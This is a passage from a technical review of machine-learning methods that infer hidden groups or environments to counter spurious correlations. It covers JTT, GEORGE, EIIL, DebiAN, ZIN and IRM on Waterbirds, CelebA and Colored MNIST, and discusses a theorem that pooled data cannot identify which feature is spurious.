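### Just Train Twice on the Waterbirds counts

Just Train Twice (JTT) keeps the first model ignorant by stopping its training early. It has three steps:

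1. Train a model with standard training for a limited number of passes through the data.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies. This is the error set $E$.
3. Train a new model on all the data, with a weight of $\lambda$ on each example in $E$ and 1 on the rest.

In the ideal case, the first model uses only the background. On Waterbirds it then misclassifies exactly the 184 landbirds on water and the 56 waterbirds on land. Weighting each of these images by $\lambda = 19$ gives the landbirds on water a total weight of 3,496, close to the 3,498 for landbirds on land. The waterbirds on land get 1,064, close to the 1,057 for waterbirds on water. The two backgrounds are then balanced within each class, so the background no longer helps predict the bird.

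Suppose that the first model has learned a little about birds and misclassifies half of the bias-conflicting images and 100 bias-aligned ones. The error set then has 220 images, about 55% of which are bias-conflicting. If both kinds of error are spread evenly over the classes, giving the images in the error set a weight of 19 raises the bias-conflicting share of each class from 5% to about 27%, well short of half.

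Liu and colleagues' error set was close to this second case. It contained about 257 images, calculated from the rates they report. They used worst-group accuracy on labelled validation data to choose 60 passes and a weight of 100.

| Group | Training images | In the error set | Share of group found | Total weight in second training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | about 4 | 0.1% | 3,900 |
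| Landbird on water | 184 | about 69 | 37% | 7,000 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 49 | 87.5% | 4,900 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | about 136 | 13% | 14,500 |

Just over half of the error set consists of waterbirds on water, which follow the spurious correlation. Liu and colleagues suspect that the first model misclassifies them because waterbirds are the rarer class. With the weights in the table, waterbirds make up about 67% of the total weight on water and 56% on land, so the background only weakly predicts the bird type. Without these images in the error set, those shares would be about 13% and 56%, and the correlation would be reversed. When Liu and colleagues removed them, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%.

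A more accurate error set is not always better. When Liu and colleagues used the true labels to upweight only the bias-conflicting images, worst-group accuracy was only 75.9%. This upweighting can balance the backgrounds but does little to correct the imbalance between classes. With a weight of 19, landbirds would still have 77% of the total weight.

On some data, JTT may identify little besides the rare class. In CivilComments, toxic comments were about 8.5 times as common in the error set as in the training data, and non-toxic comments at most 0.09 times as common, whichever of the eight identities they mentioned. JTT raised worst-group accuracy from 57.4% to 69.3%, but Liu and colleagues note that simply balancing the two classes does about as well as Group DRO on this dataset.

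JTT also resembles the objective that protects the worst-off share $\alpha$ of people, since both put more weight on high-loss examples. That objective chooses the examples again at every step, and it reached 75.9% on Waterbirds. When Liu and colleagues updated JTT's error set every 10 passes, its worst-group accuracy was 77.1%, compared with 88.6% when they updated it every 50. Frequent updates move the extra weight away from a group as the model improves on it. Keeping the set fixed avoids this, but the set then depends entirely on one early model.

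### Clusters within each class

A model can classify an example correctly and still represent it differently from the rest of its class. Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, use these differences in a method called GEORGE:

1. Train a classifier with standard training and take each example's features from the layer before the output.
2. Reduce the features to a few dimensions and cluster them separately within each class. An automatic score of how well the clusters separate sets their number, and a further search looks for small clusters that the first pass missed.
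3. Train a new model with Group DRO, using the clusters as groups.

The theory behind GEORGE assumes that each hidden group follows its own Gaussian distribution in some feature space. Sohoni and colleagues also give a more general reason to expect separate clusters. If two groups had identical distributions in the model's feature space, the model would be equally accurate on both, since its predictions depend only on the features. A large gap in accuracy therefore implies that the groups are at least partly separable, although a clustering algorithm may still separate them incorrectly.

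On Waterbirds, one cluster contained at least 91% of the waterbirds on land, but these images may have made up as little as 19% of the cluster. Group DRO uses each cluster's average loss, so the other images can mask a high loss on this group. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 63.3% to 76.2%. On CelebA it rose from 40.3% to 53.7%, far below the 89.3% that Group DRO reached with true group labels. When Sohoni and colleagues clustered features from BiT, a large pretrained image model, blond men made up 93% of the best cluster for that group instead of 14%, and worst-group accuracy reached 87.3%. BiT features did worse than the classifier's own features on the other datasets, so a developer without group labels would not know which to use.

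GEORGE can also find a hidden group without improving performance on it. In a dataset of skin lesions, 48% of the benign images contain a coloured patch, which makes them easy to classify. GEORGE separated these images from the rest. In 70% of runs, it also found a cluster in which at least 77% of the lesions had needed a biopsy, a distinction that was not among the training labels. Standard training had an AUC of 0.875 on benign lesions that needed a biopsy, compared with 0.957 overall. GEORGE reached 0.876 on these lesions, and Group DRO with true labels reached 0.875. The lesions seem to be inherently hard to classify, and reweighting does not change that.

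### The split that most violates invariance

Another approach starts from data already divided into environments, in which the spurious correlation has different strengths. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) for such data in 2019. In a two-class version of Colored MNIST, colour agrees with the label for 90% of the images in one environment and 80% in the other, while the shape of the digit is equally reliable in both. A model that uses colour would need different confidence levels in the two environments, but a model that uses shape would not. IRM looks for features $\Phi(x)$ that have the same meaning everywhere:

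$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x) = h,\, e_1] = \mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x) = h,\, e_2] \quad \text{for every } h$$

In practice, it multiplies the model's scores by a number $w$, fixed at 1, and penalises any environment in which changing $w$ would lower the loss:

$$\min_\Phi \sum_e \Big( R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\, \big\lVert \nabla_w R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\rVert_{w=1} \Big)$$

where $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, note that IRM's guarantees require linear data and many environments. They also cite a careful comparison on image tasks in which neither IRM nor similar methods consistently beat standard training.

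Their own method, EIIL, removes the need for recorded environments by turning the penalty around:

1. Train a reference model with standard training and freeze it.
2. Give every training example a probability of belonging to each of two environments, and adjust these probabilities to make the IRM penalty as large as possible.
3. Train a new model with IRM or Group DRO, using the inferred environments.

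The second step favours splits that separate the reference model's correct predictions from its errors. Larger scores would lower the loss on correctly classified examples and raise it on misclassified ones, so the gradients cancel when an environment mixes the two, and the penalty grows as the split separates them. Creager and colleagues prove that if the reference model uses only the spurious attribute, the split that most violates invariance puts the bias-aligned examples in one environment and the bias-conflicting ones in the other. On Waterbirds, a water background would then always occur with the label "waterbird" in the first environment and "landbird" in the second, so only features that don't depend on the background could have the same relationship to the label in both.

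On the two-class Colored MNIST, colour usually does not match the label at test time, and standard training reached 13.8% accuracy. IRM reached 65.5% with the original environments, and EIIL reached 68.4% with inferred ones. Random errors in 25% of the labels limit any model to 75%. EIIL did better because the original environments differ only slightly in the strength of the correlation. On Waterbirds, EIIL with Group DRO as the last step raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%. Creager and colleagues got better results there with partly trained reference models, perhaps because such models rely more on the background.

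### A network that searches for the gap

The methods above, except LfF, infer groups once and then train on them. DebiAN, from Li, Hoogs and Xu (2022), in *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks*, keeps searching while the classifier trains. A second network, the discoverer, sees images of one class and gives each a probability of belonging to group 1 or group 0. Its loss is

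$$-\log \big| \bar{P}_1 - \bar{P}_0 \big| \;-\; \log\big(1 - |s_1 - s_0|\big)$$

where $\bar{P}_1$ and $\bar{P}_0$ are the classifier's average probabilities for the correct class in the two groups, and $s_1$ and $s_0$ are the groups' shares of the images. The first term rewards a large gap. The second prevents the discoverer from putting every image in one group.

After each update of the discoverer, the classifier trains with each image weighted by one plus the probability that the image belongs to the worse-off group. The discoverer's updates depend on the current classifier, unlike those of LfF's biased network, so if the classifier unlearns one bias and starts to rely on another, the discoverer can detect the new one.

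The balancing term makes it harder to isolate a rare group. For example, suppose a classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.95 for 95 waterbirds on water and 0.20 for 5 on land. If the discoverer isolates those five, the gap is 0.75 and the total loss is 2.59, with 0.29 from the gap and 2.30 from the balancing term. If it groups them with 45 of the waterbirds on water, the gap is only 0.075, but the two groups are equal in size and the total loss is again 2.59. In this simplified case, the correct grouping therefore has no advantage. Li, Hoogs and Xu acknowledge that the term can interfere when groups are unequal. In their tests on digits with two background colours, though, removing it lowered accuracy from 72.0% to 70.6%.

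The weights are also mild, since no image can count more than double. Even if the discoverer identified exactly the five waterbirds on land, their share of the class's weight would rise only from 5% to 9.5%.

On CelebA, DebiAN reached 52.9% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 46.1% for EIIL, 43.3% for LfF and 37.9% for standard training. Li, Hoogs and Xu did not use attribute labels to decide when to stop training. LfF had reached 77.2% in Liu and colleagues' comparison, which used labelled validation data to choose settings, so the lower figures in Li, Hoogs and Xu's results may partly reflect the missing labels.

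### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Recent methods still use errors and confidence to infer groups, but they are designed to work without attribute labels in the validation set as well. Some also retrain less of the network or keep the inferred groups in the finished model. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* describes two predecessors, XRM and ExMap. XRM trains twin networks on separate halves of the data and uses each network's confident mistakes on the other half. ExMap clusters heatmaps that show which parts of an image a prediction depends on.

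Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment*, add a measure of uncertainty. Their method retrains only the last layer of an ordinary classifier, in two stages. The first teaches it to output an amount of evidence $e_k \ge 0$ for each of the $K$ classes. The class probabilities and the uncertainty $u$ are

$$p_k = \frac{e_k + 1}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}, \qquad S = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (e_k + 1)$$

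With two classes, evidence of (0, 0) and evidence of (9, 9) both give each class a probability of 50%, but $u$ is 1 in the first case, where there is no evidence, and 0.1 in the second, where there is equally strong evidence for both classes. The second stage retrains the layer on class-balanced held-out data, with a penalty for moving far from the layer's earlier weights. Each correctly classified example has a weight of 1, and each misclassified example has a weight of $u$.

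Evidential Alignment reached 92.2% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA. On CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays with groups based on race and sex, it reached 73.6%, compared with 22.0% for standard training. Ye and colleagues attribute the gains to extra weight on misclassified examples with uncertain predictions. But $u$ is never above 1, so under the published formula a misclassified example never gets more weight than a correctly classified one.

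The held-out data could explain the Waterbirds result more simply. Both stages used half of the validation set, in which each type of bird appears equally often on land and on water. Retraining a layer on such data does not encourage it to use the background, whatever the weights are. The CelebA result is better evidence for the method, because its validation set has roughly the same mix of groups as the training set.

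*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, from June 2026, builds the inferred groups into the classifier. Its neural classification tree starts with one output per class. After a round of training, each output splits into an "easy" branch for examples the model classified correctly and a "hard" branch for the rest. On Waterbirds, the next round trains four outputs: easy landbird, hard landbird, easy waterbird and hard waterbird. The hard branches have an extra nonlinear layer, and an additional loss keeps the original outputs accurate. The model assigns a new image to the class of the highest-scoring branch. That branch also shows which inferred group the image resembles.

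The method tracks the lowest validation accuracy among the groups inferred at the first split. It stops splitting when this accuracy drops below its best value so far by more than sampling error would explain.

On Waterbirds, the hard branches captured 82.2% of the landbirds on water and 74.4% of the waterbirds on land, while the easy branches kept 92.3% of the landbirds on land. Landbirds on land are so common that the remaining 7.7% would be about 269 training images, compared with 151 captured landbirds on water. If most of those 269 ended up in the hard landbird branch, they would outnumber the landbirds on water it is supposed to isolate. The paper warns of this problem when classes are very unequal.

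The table compares worst-group accuracy. Apart from Evidential Alignment, the figures are those that the June 2026 paper lists, partly from earlier work.

| Method | Attribute labels in validation? | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | Yes | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| EIIL | Yes | 87.3% | 81.3% |
| GEORGE | No | 76.2% | 53.7% |
| ExMap | No | 92.5% | 84.4% |
| Evidential Alignment | No | 92.2% | 84.4% |
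| Neural classification tree | No | 88.0% | 86.1% |

Methods that use no attribute labels have improved since GEORGE, especially on CelebA, but not on every dataset. On a version of MNIST in which the digit 8 is rare, the tree's worst-group accuracy was 93.7%, compared with 93.9% for standard training.

Methods can also mitigate an unknown bias without inferring groups. Spectral decoupling, which Pezeshki and colleagues proposed in 2020, penalises large output scores so that one easily learned feature is less likely to prevent the model from learning others.

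### When the bias is not the easiest thing to learn

Methods based on errors need a first model that has learned the bias and little else. The June 2026 paper proves how well this works under ideal conditions. Its result is the earlier formula for an imperfect attribute classifier, with the biased model as the classifier. If 5% of the examples are bias-conflicting and the first model's predictions follow the biasing attribute 98% of the time, bias-conflicting examples make up 72% of its errors. Such a model would misclassify 98% of the bias-conflicting images, whereas JTT's first model misclassified only about half of them.

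Creager and colleagues tested what happens when the reference model does not learn the bias. In their two-class Colored MNIST, they varied the share of wrong labels. When more than 20% were wrong, colour predicted the recorded label better than shape did, so the reference model learned colour, and EIIL matched or beat IRM with the original environments. When less than 10% were wrong, the reference model learned shape. EIIL then inferred environments that discouraged the use of shape, and it failed on data where standard training did well. EIIL worked at every noise level when given a hand-built reference model that used only colour, so the failure came from the reference model, not the later steps.

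Nam and colleagues argue that biases harder to learn than the target are benign and need no correction. Their swapped experiments support this when the difference in difficulty is large. But this helps developers little, because they cannot check in advance whether an unknown bias is benign. Creager and colleagues' test shows that applying the method to a benign bias can itself do harm.

The reply also fails when a dataset has two harmful biases of unequal strength. Li, Hoogs and Xu gave each digit a left and a right background colour, which matched the digit in 99% and 95% of the training images respectively. LfF's biased network learned only the left colour. Compared with standard training, LfF raised accuracy from 27.5% to 98.6% when only the left colour conflicted with the digit, but lowered it from 97.1% to 4.7% when only the right one did. The final model therefore relied on the right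 colour instead of the left.

### Mislabelled examples look like bias-conflicting ones

Wrong labels mislead error-based methods much as they mislead objectives that protect the people with the highest losses. Nam and colleagues note that neural networks tend to fit wrong labels late in training, as they do bias-conflicting examples. Suppose that 5% of the Waterbirds labels were wrong at random and JTT's first model used only the background. Its errors would be split evenly between 228 correctly labelled bias-conflicting images and 228 mislabelled bias-aligned images.

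Evidential Alignment's weights could be one defence against wrong labels. A mislabelled image that the model confidently classifies as something else has a low $u$, so it has little influence on the retrained layer. But a strongly biased model is also confident when it classifies a waterbird on land as a landbird, so the weights would also suppress many of the examples that could correct the bias.

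### Weak and sparse biases

Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, argue that the standard benchmarks make group inference look easier than it is. They measure the magnitude of a bias for each value $a$ of the attribute, as the divergence between the overall mix of classes and the mix among examples with that value:

$$\rho_a = \mathrm{KL}\big(P(Y)\,\|\,P(Y \mid A=a)\big)$$

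The prevalence of the bias is the share of examples whose value has a magnitude above some threshold. In Waterbirds, the magnitude is 0.43 for land and 0.96 for water. Both exceed a threshold of 0.1, so every image counts and the prevalence is 1. Kuang and colleagues report a prevalence of 1 for the benchmarks they examined, but 0.08 for COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which men are associated with skateboards, and 0.15 for the COMPAS data on reoffending.

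When prevalence is low, most examples are neither bias-aligned nor bias-conflicting. A bias-capturing model can learn the target from these neutral examples, so its loss on them is low. LfF then gives them little weight, although they are the best source of information about the target. Kuang and colleagues tested this on versions of Colored MNIST. The figures are accuracy on bias-conflicting test images, except in the last row, which gives overall accuracy after training on unbiased data.

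| Bias in the training data | Standard training | LfF | LfF with target features destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and widespread | 48.5% | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Strong but sparse | 85.2% | 58.0% | 90.6% |
| Weak and sparse | 91.1% | 68.4% | 91.0% |
| None | 94.1% | 70.2% | 93.2% |

LfF helped only with the strong and widespread bias. In the other cases it lowered accuracy by more than 20 points, even on the bias-conflicting images it was supposed to help.

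Two datasets are a narrow basis for a claim about real-world bias, and some natural data fall in between. By the same measure and threshold, CelebA has a prevalence of about 0.42, because hair colour differs sharply from the overall mix among men but not among women. JTT still improved worst-group accuracy on CelebA. But the results on unbiased data hold however common sparse biases are, and they matter to a developer who only suspects a bias, because there may be none.

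The last column of the table shows the remedy that Kuang and colleagues propose. They destroy the target features in the images used to train the bias-capturing model, for example by cutting each image into patches and shuffling them. This removes the digit's shape but keeps its colour, so the model can learn only the bias. For text, they shuffle the words. The developer no longer needs to know the bias, but must know what defines the target and how to remove it without also removing the bias. Patch shuffling, for example, would also destroy a bias that depended on shape.

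The remedy worked less well on harder data. With unbiased photographs of ten kinds of object, it raised LfF's accuracy from 52.0% to 57.3%, but standard training reached 67.9%. It also raised JTT's worst-group accuracy, from 73.1% to 81.6% on CelebA and from 73.0% to 75.7% on MultiNLI, where standard training reached 76.4%.

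## Can an unknown bias be identified from the data alone?

If the training data contain only inputs and target labels, no method can be sure of telling a spurious feature from a genuine one, however many examples there are. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove this by showing that two different processes can generate the same data and disagree about which feature is spurious. The result rests on four premises:

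- The training data combine several environments, and nobody recorded which example came from which.
- The method sees only the inputs $X$ and the labels $Y$.
- The genuine features $X_v$ are the direct causes of the label, so $P(Y \mid X_v)$ is the same in every environment. All other features are spurious ($X_s$).
- Causes, effects and random noise may be related in any way.

### One dataset, two explanations

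The example uses images of digits with two shapes and two colours. In the pooled data, shape agrees with the label for 75% of the images and colour for 85%. Two processes could have produced these figures, each with two environments of equal size:

- In the two-class Colored MNIST, shape determines the label, apart from 25% random errors. Colour then follows the label, with 80% agreement in environment 1 and 90% in environment 2.
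- In a variant called MCOLOR, colour determines the label, apart from 15% random errors. Shape then follows the label, with 80% agreement in environment 1 and 70% in environment 2.

| Agrees with the label | Colored MNIST, env. 1 | Colored MNIST, env. 2 | Colored MNIST, pooled | MCOLOR, env. 1 | MCOLOR, env. 2 | MCOLOR, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 60.0% | 67.5% | 63.75% | 68.0% | 59.5% | 63.75% |
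| Shape only | 15.0% | 7.5% | 11.25% | 12.0% | 10.5% | 11.25% |
| Colour only | 20.0% | 22.5% | 21.25% | 17.0% | 25.5% | 21.25% |
| Neither | 5.0% | 2.5% | 3.75% | 3.0% | 4.5% | 3.75% |

The pooled columns are identical because the varying rates average to the same values. For the top row,

$$0.75 \times \frac{0.8 + 0.9}{2} \;=\; 0.75 \times 0.85 \;=\; \frac{0.8+0.7}{2} \times 0.85 \;=\; 0.6375$$

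The two classes are equally common and behave alike, so the four shares describe the pooled data completely. If the environments were recorded, the bias would be easy to identify. In Colored MNIST, shape's agreement with the label stays at 75% across environments while colour's varies, and in MCOLOR, colour's stays at 85% while shape's varies. Pooling the environments removes this difference.

Theorem 1 generalises the example. For pooled data in which the spurious features are related to the label, there is always another set of genuine features that includes at least one of the spurious ones and generates the same $P(X, Y)$. With one genuine feature, the proof constructs the alternative in three steps:

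1. Treat the spurious feature $X_s$ as the cause.
2. Generate the label from it with a random number $\eta$ between 0 and 1, using the inverse of the conditional distribution, $Y' = F^{-1}_{Y \mid X_s}(\eta)$. For an image whose colour indicates class 1, this means choosing class 0 if $\eta \le 0.15$ and class 1 otherwise.
3. Generate the old genuine feature from $Y'$ and $X_s$ in the same way, with a second random number.

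The result has the right distribution because any joint distribution can be factored in any order:

$$P(X_s)\, P(Y \mid X_s)\, P(X_v \mid Y, X_s) \;=\; P(X_v, X_s, Y)$$

If there are several genuine features, the proof swaps only one of them. It constructs the pooled distribution but not the environments. The digit example provides those by splitting 75% into 80% and 70%.

### The same methods on both datasets

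Lin and colleagues trained several methods on both datasets and tested them on images where the spurious feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

| Method | Environments given? | Colored MNIST (shape is genuine) | MCOLOR (colour is genuine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training on the genuine feature only | No | 72.1% | 85.0% |
| Standard training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
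| Learning from Failure (LfF) | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Standard training relies mainly on colour on both datasets. This fits the pooled data best, since colour is right almost twice as often as shape when the two disagree. Training accuracy was 86.4% on Colored MNIST and 86.3% on MCOLOR, so a developer would have seen no sign in training of a problem with the first dataset. LfF also relies mainly on colour, while EIIL relies on shape. Each of these three methods does well only on the dataset where the feature it relies on is the right one, and does worse than random guessing on the other. IRM uses the recorded environments to choose shape on Colored MNIST and colour on MCOLOR.

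A better algorithm could not close this gap without more information. If a rule ignores the environments and picks the indicated class whenever shape and colour agree, its expected accuracies on the two tests add up to at most 95 points, the total for always following colour. IRM, which uses the environments, has accuracies that add up to 151 points.

EIIL's preference for shape follows from the pooled shares. Its reference model learns colour, the better predictor, so EIIL separates the images whose colour agrees with the label from the rest. Shape agrees with the label for 75% of the images in both parts (63.75/85 and 11.25/15), so it looks stable. But if the reference model had learned shape, EIIL would have split the images by whether their shape agrees with the label, and colour would have looked just as stable, at 85% in both parts.

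### What the inference methods assume

Methods that infer hidden groups can still work because each assumes something about the bias that cannot be confirmed from the inputs and labels. LfF, JTT and EIIL assume that the first model relies on the spurious feature, and GEORGE assumes that the hidden groups form separate clusters. Heterogeneous risk minimisation (HRM) alternates between inferring environments and learning features that are stable across them. It assumes that spurious features differ more between clusters of examples than genuine features do.

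For the idea that networks learn the spurious feature first, *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives an explicit condition in a simple linear model. The genuine feature has strength $\beta_c$, the spurious one has strength $\beta_s$, and the spurious one agrees with the label with probability $\alpha$. The condition is

$$\beta_s\,(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c$$

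At the start of training, the two sides are proportional to how fast the weights on the two features grow. The spurious feature has to be only 1.1 times as strong as the genuine one at 95% agreement, but five times as strong at 60%. A developer facing an unknown bias knows neither $\beta_s$ nor $\alpha$. *Complexity Matters* (2024) reports that methods such as JTT have trouble identifying the minority groups when the network does not learn the two features in clearly separate phases.

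Success on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a method's assumption holds elsewhere. *Invariant Learning with Annotation-free Environments* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert) infers environments from the internal features of an ordinary classifier. On Colored MNIST, it performs about as well as methods that need environment labels. But any method that uses only inputs and labels and does well on Colored MNIST must do badly on MCOLOR.

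Data with several biases need stronger assumptions. Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, derive two conditions that inferred groups must meet. No spurious information may predict the label in the same way in every group, and every group must have the same mix of classes. EIIL's groups meet both conditions on the coloured digits. But suppose the data have two spurious features that are independent of each other within each class, and one agrees with the label 90% of the time and the other 80%. If EIIL splits the data by the 90% feature, the 80% feature still agrees with the label 80% of the time in both groups, so the first condition fails and the final model can rely on that feature. EIIL's groups also failed the class-mix condition on MultiNLI's sentence pairs, where the ratio of one class to another was 2.87 in one group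 and 0.17 in the other.

### Using time or location to find the environments

Developers often have information about when or where each example was collected. ZIN, the method that Lin and colleagues propose, uses such an auxiliary variable $Z$ to infer environments. A function $\rho$ receives only $Z$ and divides each example's weight among $K$ environments. The objective is

$$\min_{\omega,\Phi}\;\max_{\rho,\{\omega_k\}}\; R(\omega,\Phi) + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[R_{\rho^{(k)}}(\omega,\Phi) - R_{\rho^{(k)}}(\omega_k,\Phi)\Big]$$

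Here $\Phi$ selects features, $\omega$ is a classifier shared by all environments, and $\omega_k$ is a classifier fitted to environment $k$ alone. $R$ is the average loss, and $R_{\rho^{(k)}}$ is the part of it that comes from environment $k$. The bracket measures how much the loss in environment $k$ falls when $\omega_k$ replaces the shared classifier. For a genuine feature this reduction is zero, because the feature's relationship to the label is the same in every environment. ZIN searches for the split that makes the total reduction largest, and then for features that still perform well under that split.

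Suppose that the images in Colored MNIST had dates and that all of environment 1 came before environment 2. With ideal classifiers, the terms of the objective would be:

| Features used | Loss on the pooled data | Gain from separate classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.811 bits | 0 |
| Colour | 0.610 bits | 0.014 bits |
| Both | 0.511 bits | 0.012 bits |

ZIN would select shape alone only if the penalty weight $\lambda$ were above about 24. The weight has to be this large because the agreement between colour and label differs by only ten percentage points between the environments.

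The auxiliary variable must meet two conditions, where $H$ is the loss of the best possible classifier:

$$H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_v) \quad \text{for every } \rho$$

$$H(Y \mid X_s^k) - H(Y \mid X_s^k, \rho(Z)) \ge C > 0 \quad \text{for some } \rho, \text{ for each spurious feature } X_s^k$$

$Z$ must add no information about the label once the genuine features are known, or ZIN may drop a genuine feature. Every spurious correlation must also vary with $Z$, or ZIN may keep a spurious feature. Under some technical assumptions, Lin and colleagues prove that these two conditions are necessary and sufficient for ZIN to choose the right features from a given list. The proof does not cover features that a deep network learns. A developer cannot test the first condition directly without knowing which features are genuine.

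In simulated data where the spurious correlation changed from north to south but not from east to west, the choice of $Z$ made a large difference:

| Auxiliary variable | Accuracy in the worst test environment |
|---|---|
| Both coordinates | 77.3% |
| North–south coordinate | 77.2% |
| East–west coordinate | 16.8% |
| The inputs $X$ | 26.0% |
| The inputs and labels | 58.9% |

The last row shows why $Z$ has to come from outside the inputs and labels. If $\rho$ has access to the label, it can sort the examples by class, which makes even the genuine features look unstable. EIIL has no general guarantee because, as Lin and colleagues point out, it assigns each training example to an environment individually and so can sort them this way.

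On real data, ZIN classified land cover in satellite records from Africa after training on other continents. Its accuracy was 66.1% with location as $Z$ and 62.5% with climate, compared with 64.8% for EIIL and 58.3% for standard training. Climate helps determine what grows in a place, so it breaks the first condition. On CelebA photographs, where smiling was spuriously correlated with sex, ZIN's accuracy in the worst test environment rose from 47.6% with one auxiliary attribute to 67.3% with seven. IRM reached 75.0% with environments based on recorded sex. One of the seven attributes was "high cheekbones", which may also break the first condition, since smiling raises the cheeks.

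Treating every date as its own environment is not a safe alternative. *Continuous Invariance Learning* (2023) analyses REx, a method that penalises differences in loss between environments. With one example per environment, REx can have at least a one-in-four chance of failing to identify the genuine feature.

### Later attempts to relax the conditions

*Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) proposes TIVA, which searches the inputs for an auxiliary variable statistically independent of the label. A photograph's lighting, for example, might be unrelated to the type of bird but related to how often waterbirds appear on water. TIVA assumes faithfulness, which means that effects never cancel out in a way that makes variables connected in the causal graph look independent. An input variable that is independent of the label then cannot be an effect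 of it, so it adds no information about the label once the label's direct causes are known. This satisfies ZIN's first condition.

The extra information that the theorem requires is faithfulness and the existence of a suitable independent part. TIVA has no such part to use in the two-feature example, because shape and colour both predict the label. Its results also vary by dataset. TIVA reached 68.3% on land cover, above ZIN, but at best 60.3% in the worst CelebA environment, below ZIN's 67.3%.

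Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, study graphs such as molecules, where part of the graph determines the label. They require the environments to vary every spurious correlation, and the same part, genuine or spurious, to be more strongly related to the label in every environment. They write that the second requirement resolves the example in *ZIN*. It does not seem to, because colour is the stronger predictor in all four environments of that example, although it is spurious in Colored MNIST and genuine in MCOLOR. The guarantee for their method, GALA, also assumes a split of the data in which the spurious parts of the two subsets are unrelated within each class, and it seems to depend mostly on this assumption.

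GALA outperformed standard training in tests with both kinds of imbalance, reaching 72.5% compared with 42.7% when the spurious part was the better predictor, and 84.3% compared with 77.3% when the genuine part was. But these tests varied the strength of the correlations, so they don't address the example in *ZIN*. That would require swapping the roles of the two parts while keeping the pooled data the same.

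Another way around the theorem is to restrict the form of the data. *Disentangling Mixtures of Unknown Causal Interventions* (Kumar and Sinha, 2022) shows that data pooled from different interventions on a known causal network cannot be separated in general, but can be under two further assumptions. *Learning Mixtures of Unknown Causal Interventions* (Kumar, Shiragur and Uhler, 2024) shows how to separate such mixtures without knowing the causal graph, provided that the relationships are linear and the noise is Gaussian. The form matters because it determines whether pooling can be detectable. A mixture of two different Gaussian distributions is not itself Gaussian, whereas an equal mixture of 80% and 90% agreement is indistinguishable from a constant 85%.

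### Recorded environments may not be enough

Environment labels solve the digit example, but they are not always enough. In simulations with two features, *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) found that two sets of features could both look stable across two environments, and that adding a third environment resolved the ambiguity. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) shows that stability across known environments identifies the direct causes of the label only under additional assumptions. Without them, a stable set of features can omit some of the causes or include effects of the label.

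How much the environments differ can matter more than how many there are. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measure this difference with a parameter $\gamma$. In a linear model where the environments change only how the spurious features follow the label, the genuine features are unidentifiable if those relationships do not change at all. Otherwise, if every spurious direction varies enough, the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to

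$$\frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2}$$

where $d$ is the number of feature dimensions, $k$ the number of genuine ones and $|\mathcal{E}|$ the number of environments. Halving the difference between environments therefore quadruples the data needed. In simulations, raising $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of genuine features that the method found from 20% to 100%.

The Waterbirds results are weaker evidence because the "high diversity" setting weakened the bias itself, which helps any method. IRM's worst-group accuracy rose from 74% to 86% in that setting, but standard training's also rose, from 68% to 84%.

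Even when the data contain the answer, it can be too hard to compute. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) proves that deciding whether two environments share any non-trivial stable predictor is NP-hard, even for linear relationships. Zhou and colleagues construct cases in which an exhaustive search succeeds with a moderate amount of data, but no fast algorithm does if an unproven hardness assumption holds. Both results concern worst cases, and both papers describe conditions under which efficient methods work.

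### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every process consistent with the data, but a method may still work on a particular dataset. Developers often know something that excludes one of the explanations. For example, someone who collected labels for the shapes of digits knows that the labels do not refer to colour. That is enough to choose between Colored MNIST and MCOLOR, although the pixels and labels do not contain this information.

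If a feature such as shape predicts the label perfectly in the pooled data, it must also do so in every training environment. A developer who assumes that each spurious correlation varies between these environments could then conclude that shape is genuine. This would help with data like Waterbirds, where the bird always matches the label but the background does not. But the assumption could be wrong, and with limited data a network may still rely on the background.

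The theorem also does not prevent a method from finding candidate biases. A method can use the pooled digits to establish that shape and colour both predict the label, and to find the 32.5% of images for which they predict different labels. A person could then look at those images and decide which feature the model should use.

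## What does a small set of labelled examples change?

A few hundred examples with attribute labels can settle which attribute to treat as the bias, which pooled data leave open, because the developer has already made that choice by recording the attribute. The developer can either fit part of the model to these examples or hold them out and use worst-group accuracy on them to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Many methods described as needing no group labels have relied on labelled examples in this second way.

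### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested whether a network that relies on the background has nevertheless learned to recognise birds. They trained networks on versions of Waterbirds that differed in how strongly bird type correlated with background, then tested them on ordinary images and on the same birds against a plain grey background.

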